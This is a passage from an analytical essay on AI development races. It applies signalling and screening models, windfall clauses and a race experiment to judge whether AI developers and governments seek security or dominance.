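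The threshold depends only on the ratio of G to S, but the value of evidence also depends on their size. At a trust of 0.41, a government that opposes the developer expects to lose 0.41 × S. Learning the developer's true motive would save it that amount, so this knowledge would be worth ten times as much if both losses were ten times larger.

### Recognising pooling

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that leaders of Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed slower AI development within a nine-hour period on 12 September 2026. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, posted "Dario is right" within about an hour of Dario Amodei's essay. Either type of developer would have joined in, because the endorsements required almost no sacrifice and members of Congress were pressing for action shortly before an election.

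The share of developers that adopt an act limits how much it can reveal about their type. Suppose an observer thinks 30% of developers are security-seeking and the rest are greedy, and 95% of all developers adopt the act. Even if every security-seeking developer adopts it, so do about 93% of the greedy ones, and the likelihood ratio in favor of security-seeking is at most 1.08. If only half of developers adopt it, the ratio could be as high as 3.5, though it may be much lower.

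Another sign of pooling is that developers abandon a restraint when keeping it would mean giving up too much, as four companies did with their bans on military work. This doesn't prove that all of them are greedy. In Kydd's game, both types hold back when the stakes are low and race when they are high, so observers learn something about a developer's type only when the stakes are in between. Observers should therefore track a restraint as it becomes harder to keep and note which developers abandon it first.

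That same night, David Sacks, a former Trump official, tried to set a harder test by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their endorsements were a bid for regulatory capture (rules that favour the companies they are supposed to control) or an "election-season psyop". But a security-seeking company might also refuse. Amodei warned in his essay that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

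In an interview published that Saturday, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, a step Anthropic didn't copy. Postponing a listing costs more than posting on social media, but the company gives up money rather than a research lead, so the step deserves only a modest likelihood ratio.

### Offers that only one type would accept

An observer can also screen developers, using an offer that only one type would accept to tell the types apart. A verified limit on everyone's training looks suitable, because security-seekers prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome.

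But a greedy developer may also accept the offer, just as it might accept a binding rule. If it refuses, it reveals that it is greedy and the observer races, so the greedy developer gets a payoff of 0 instead of the 1 it gets from mutual restraint. The offer separates the types only if a greedy developer would rather be identified as greedy than sign.

A developer far in the lead might make that choice, because it expects to win an open race. Otherwise the observer can add terms that hurt a greedy developer more than a security-seeking one. Suppose the leader must also wait for its rivals to catch up, and this lowers the payoff by 1.2 for a greedy leader and 0.5 for a security-seeking one. The greedy leader would then get −0.2 from signing, less than the 0 it gets from a general race. The security-seeker would get 1.5 and would sign.

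These terms work only with good inspection. Suppose inspectors catch 30% of cheating, and a leader that cheats gets 2 if undetected and 0 if caught. Signing and cheating is then worth 1.4 on average. The extra terms reduce that to 0.2 for the greedy leader, so it still signs. If inspectors catch 80% of cheating, it refuses.

A greedy developer might also sign because it expects the agreement to collapse before it needs to break the terms, or because the agreement keeps out newcomers. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan partly because a few powerful companies from one country would agree on the limits (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

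A company that refuses a limit on AI may not be acting out of greed. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that by 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI, basing their complaint on the companies' public statements. A company's lawyers might now tell it to reject a limit that its leaders want. A government should remove this legal risk before it treats a refusal as evidence of greed.

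Under Lifland's proposal, the United States would pause, offer China a deal and resume only if China refused. This resembles a screen, but a greedy China would also accept if it expected to lose the resumed race, so the United States would get its slowdown without learning much about China's motive. Lifland would probably settle for that, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead allows.

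Withdrawing from a region to see what a rising state does there is also a form of screening. *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (Yoder 2019) finds that a declining state learns most if it withdraws early, while it is still strong. Yoder's dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, applies the idea to Britain's withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere, which accompanied a rapprochement with the United States, and to America's withdrawal from Eastern Europe at the start of the Cold War. A government that wanted to test an AI company this way would have to do so while it could still restrain the company.

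### Raising the stakes in steps

An observer who can't find a good screen can start with small agreements and build up. Amodei's September essay describes four levels of agreement between governments, which Huamani and Chan list from easiest to hardest:

1. a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
2. tests of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body
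3. a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself
4. a substantial limit on the overall rate of AI development, or even a pause

A greedy government would accept the first level, since it doesn't want terrorists to have biological weapons either. Amodei argues that the speed limit "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". If he is right, the speed limit will be easier to agree on, but signing it will be weaker evidence of a signatory's motives. In Kydd's game, at a trust of 0.30, a greedy developer refuses a first step only if that step is worth at least 60% of what comes later.

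Small steps are still useful because they limit what an observer loses if the other side cheats early, give inspectors practice, and may expose greedy developers too impatient to wait. A patient greedy developer will keep every small agreement and cheat on the big one, so no step should be much larger than the one before.

The steps should also concern the same issue. Kydd gives the example of a trade treaty followed by a security treaty. Yoder objects that two states can want the same things in trade and still be enemies over security. Similarly, a government's good record on biological weapons is weak evidence of how it would use a lead in AI.

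How long a developer stays in an agreement can also be informative. Reich's *Dynamic Screening* models a crisis in which each state can fight, give in or keep negotiating at a loss to itself. The states most willing to fight do so early, and the least willing give in early. Those in the middle negotiate longest, and their rivals learn about them gradually. The model is about resolve, not good intentions, but agreements to slow down may follow a similar pattern. A developer that leaves early might be very greedy, or it might be too vulnerable to its rivals to stay.

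### Changing what the winner gets

Binding rules can make motive matter less, because a large enough penalty restrains both types. Suppose a developer in the invented case gets a decisive lead, and a rule would stop a greedy developer from exploiting it nine times in ten. If there is a 41% chance that the developer is security-seeking, the rule cuts the chance of exploitation from 59% to about 6%. Outside access, the best evidence in that case, lowered the estimate only to 32%.

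A rule can also shrink the prize, as a windfall clause would by making the winner donate much of its profit. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a clause to an earlier model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The race works like this:

1. Each company has a capability, which chance decides, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
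2. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The highest score wins.
3. The winner's safety, s, is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A disaster leaves everyone with 0.
4. Without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, is how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster.

Suppose the companies know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be the runner-up's payoff. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. The leader can therefore raise its safety only until these two payoffs are equal, at s = Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster.

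The clause makes losing less bad, so the runner-up has less reason to cut corners and the leader can be safer. How well this works depends on what the companies think of the donations. The table assumes they consider a donated prize 20% as bad as a disaster.

| Share of the prize pledged | Leader's safety | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 |
| About 65% | 100% | 0.87 |
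| All of it | 100% | 0.80 |

The leader more than doubles its average payoff by promising to give away about two-thirds of the prize. Companies also gain more from the clause when the race is more dangerous. When two companies don't yet know who will lead, enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 2, the risk of disaster without a clause is 23%. Both companies do better by pledging everything if they think a donated prize is less than 42% as bad as a disaster. With five companies, the risk is 45% and the threshold rises to 67%.

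Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed, so a security-seeker needn't fear being bound alone, but any one company can block it. A leader whose lead is at least e would choose full safety anyway, so it would only lose by signing. A greedy developer that wants control might think a shared prize is almost as bad as a disaster, in which case the clause would take away its winnings without making it much safer.

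The model also treats the prize as something the winner can divide, such as money, but a winner could donate its profits and keep its power over others. Such a winner might even be strong enough to ignore the courts, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. The clause is more promising for calming a race between frightened companies than for restraining a greedy company that has already won.

### Whether motives are the wrong target

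If incentives matter this much, observers may be wasting their time trying to work out developers' motives. In the opening tables, both types race when their rival races. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a race to the bottom in which every company spends less on safety than it would like, and Rosenstock notes that well-intentioned companies may be unable to afford better practices. If a security-seeking company loses control of its AI, its good intentions won't reduce the harm.

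An experiment gives this objection some support. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people race in pairs. Each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

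The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, and being willing to take risks isn't the same as wanting to dominate others. But if people behave like this in real races, reducing the pressure on developers may prevent more accidents than finding out which developers have good intentions.

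The objection is right about a close race, and an observer who mainly fears accidents in the next year should work on reducing the pressure to race. But the two tables differ when the rival holds back, and a developer with a decisive lead is in a similar position because nobody can make it race. Its choices are freest then, so a security-seeker could stop, while a greedy developer would start to use its lead. Amodei argues in his November essay that how dangerous AI becomes is largely up to its developers and the societies that govern it.

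An observer therefore has to judge motive from conduct under pressure, before a developer gets that far ahead. The experiment is slightly encouraging, since players who chose unsafe development in the first round were more likely to choose it later. However, that link was only marginally significant once the researchers controlled for how each race was going, and they did not test what a player would do to the loser after winning.
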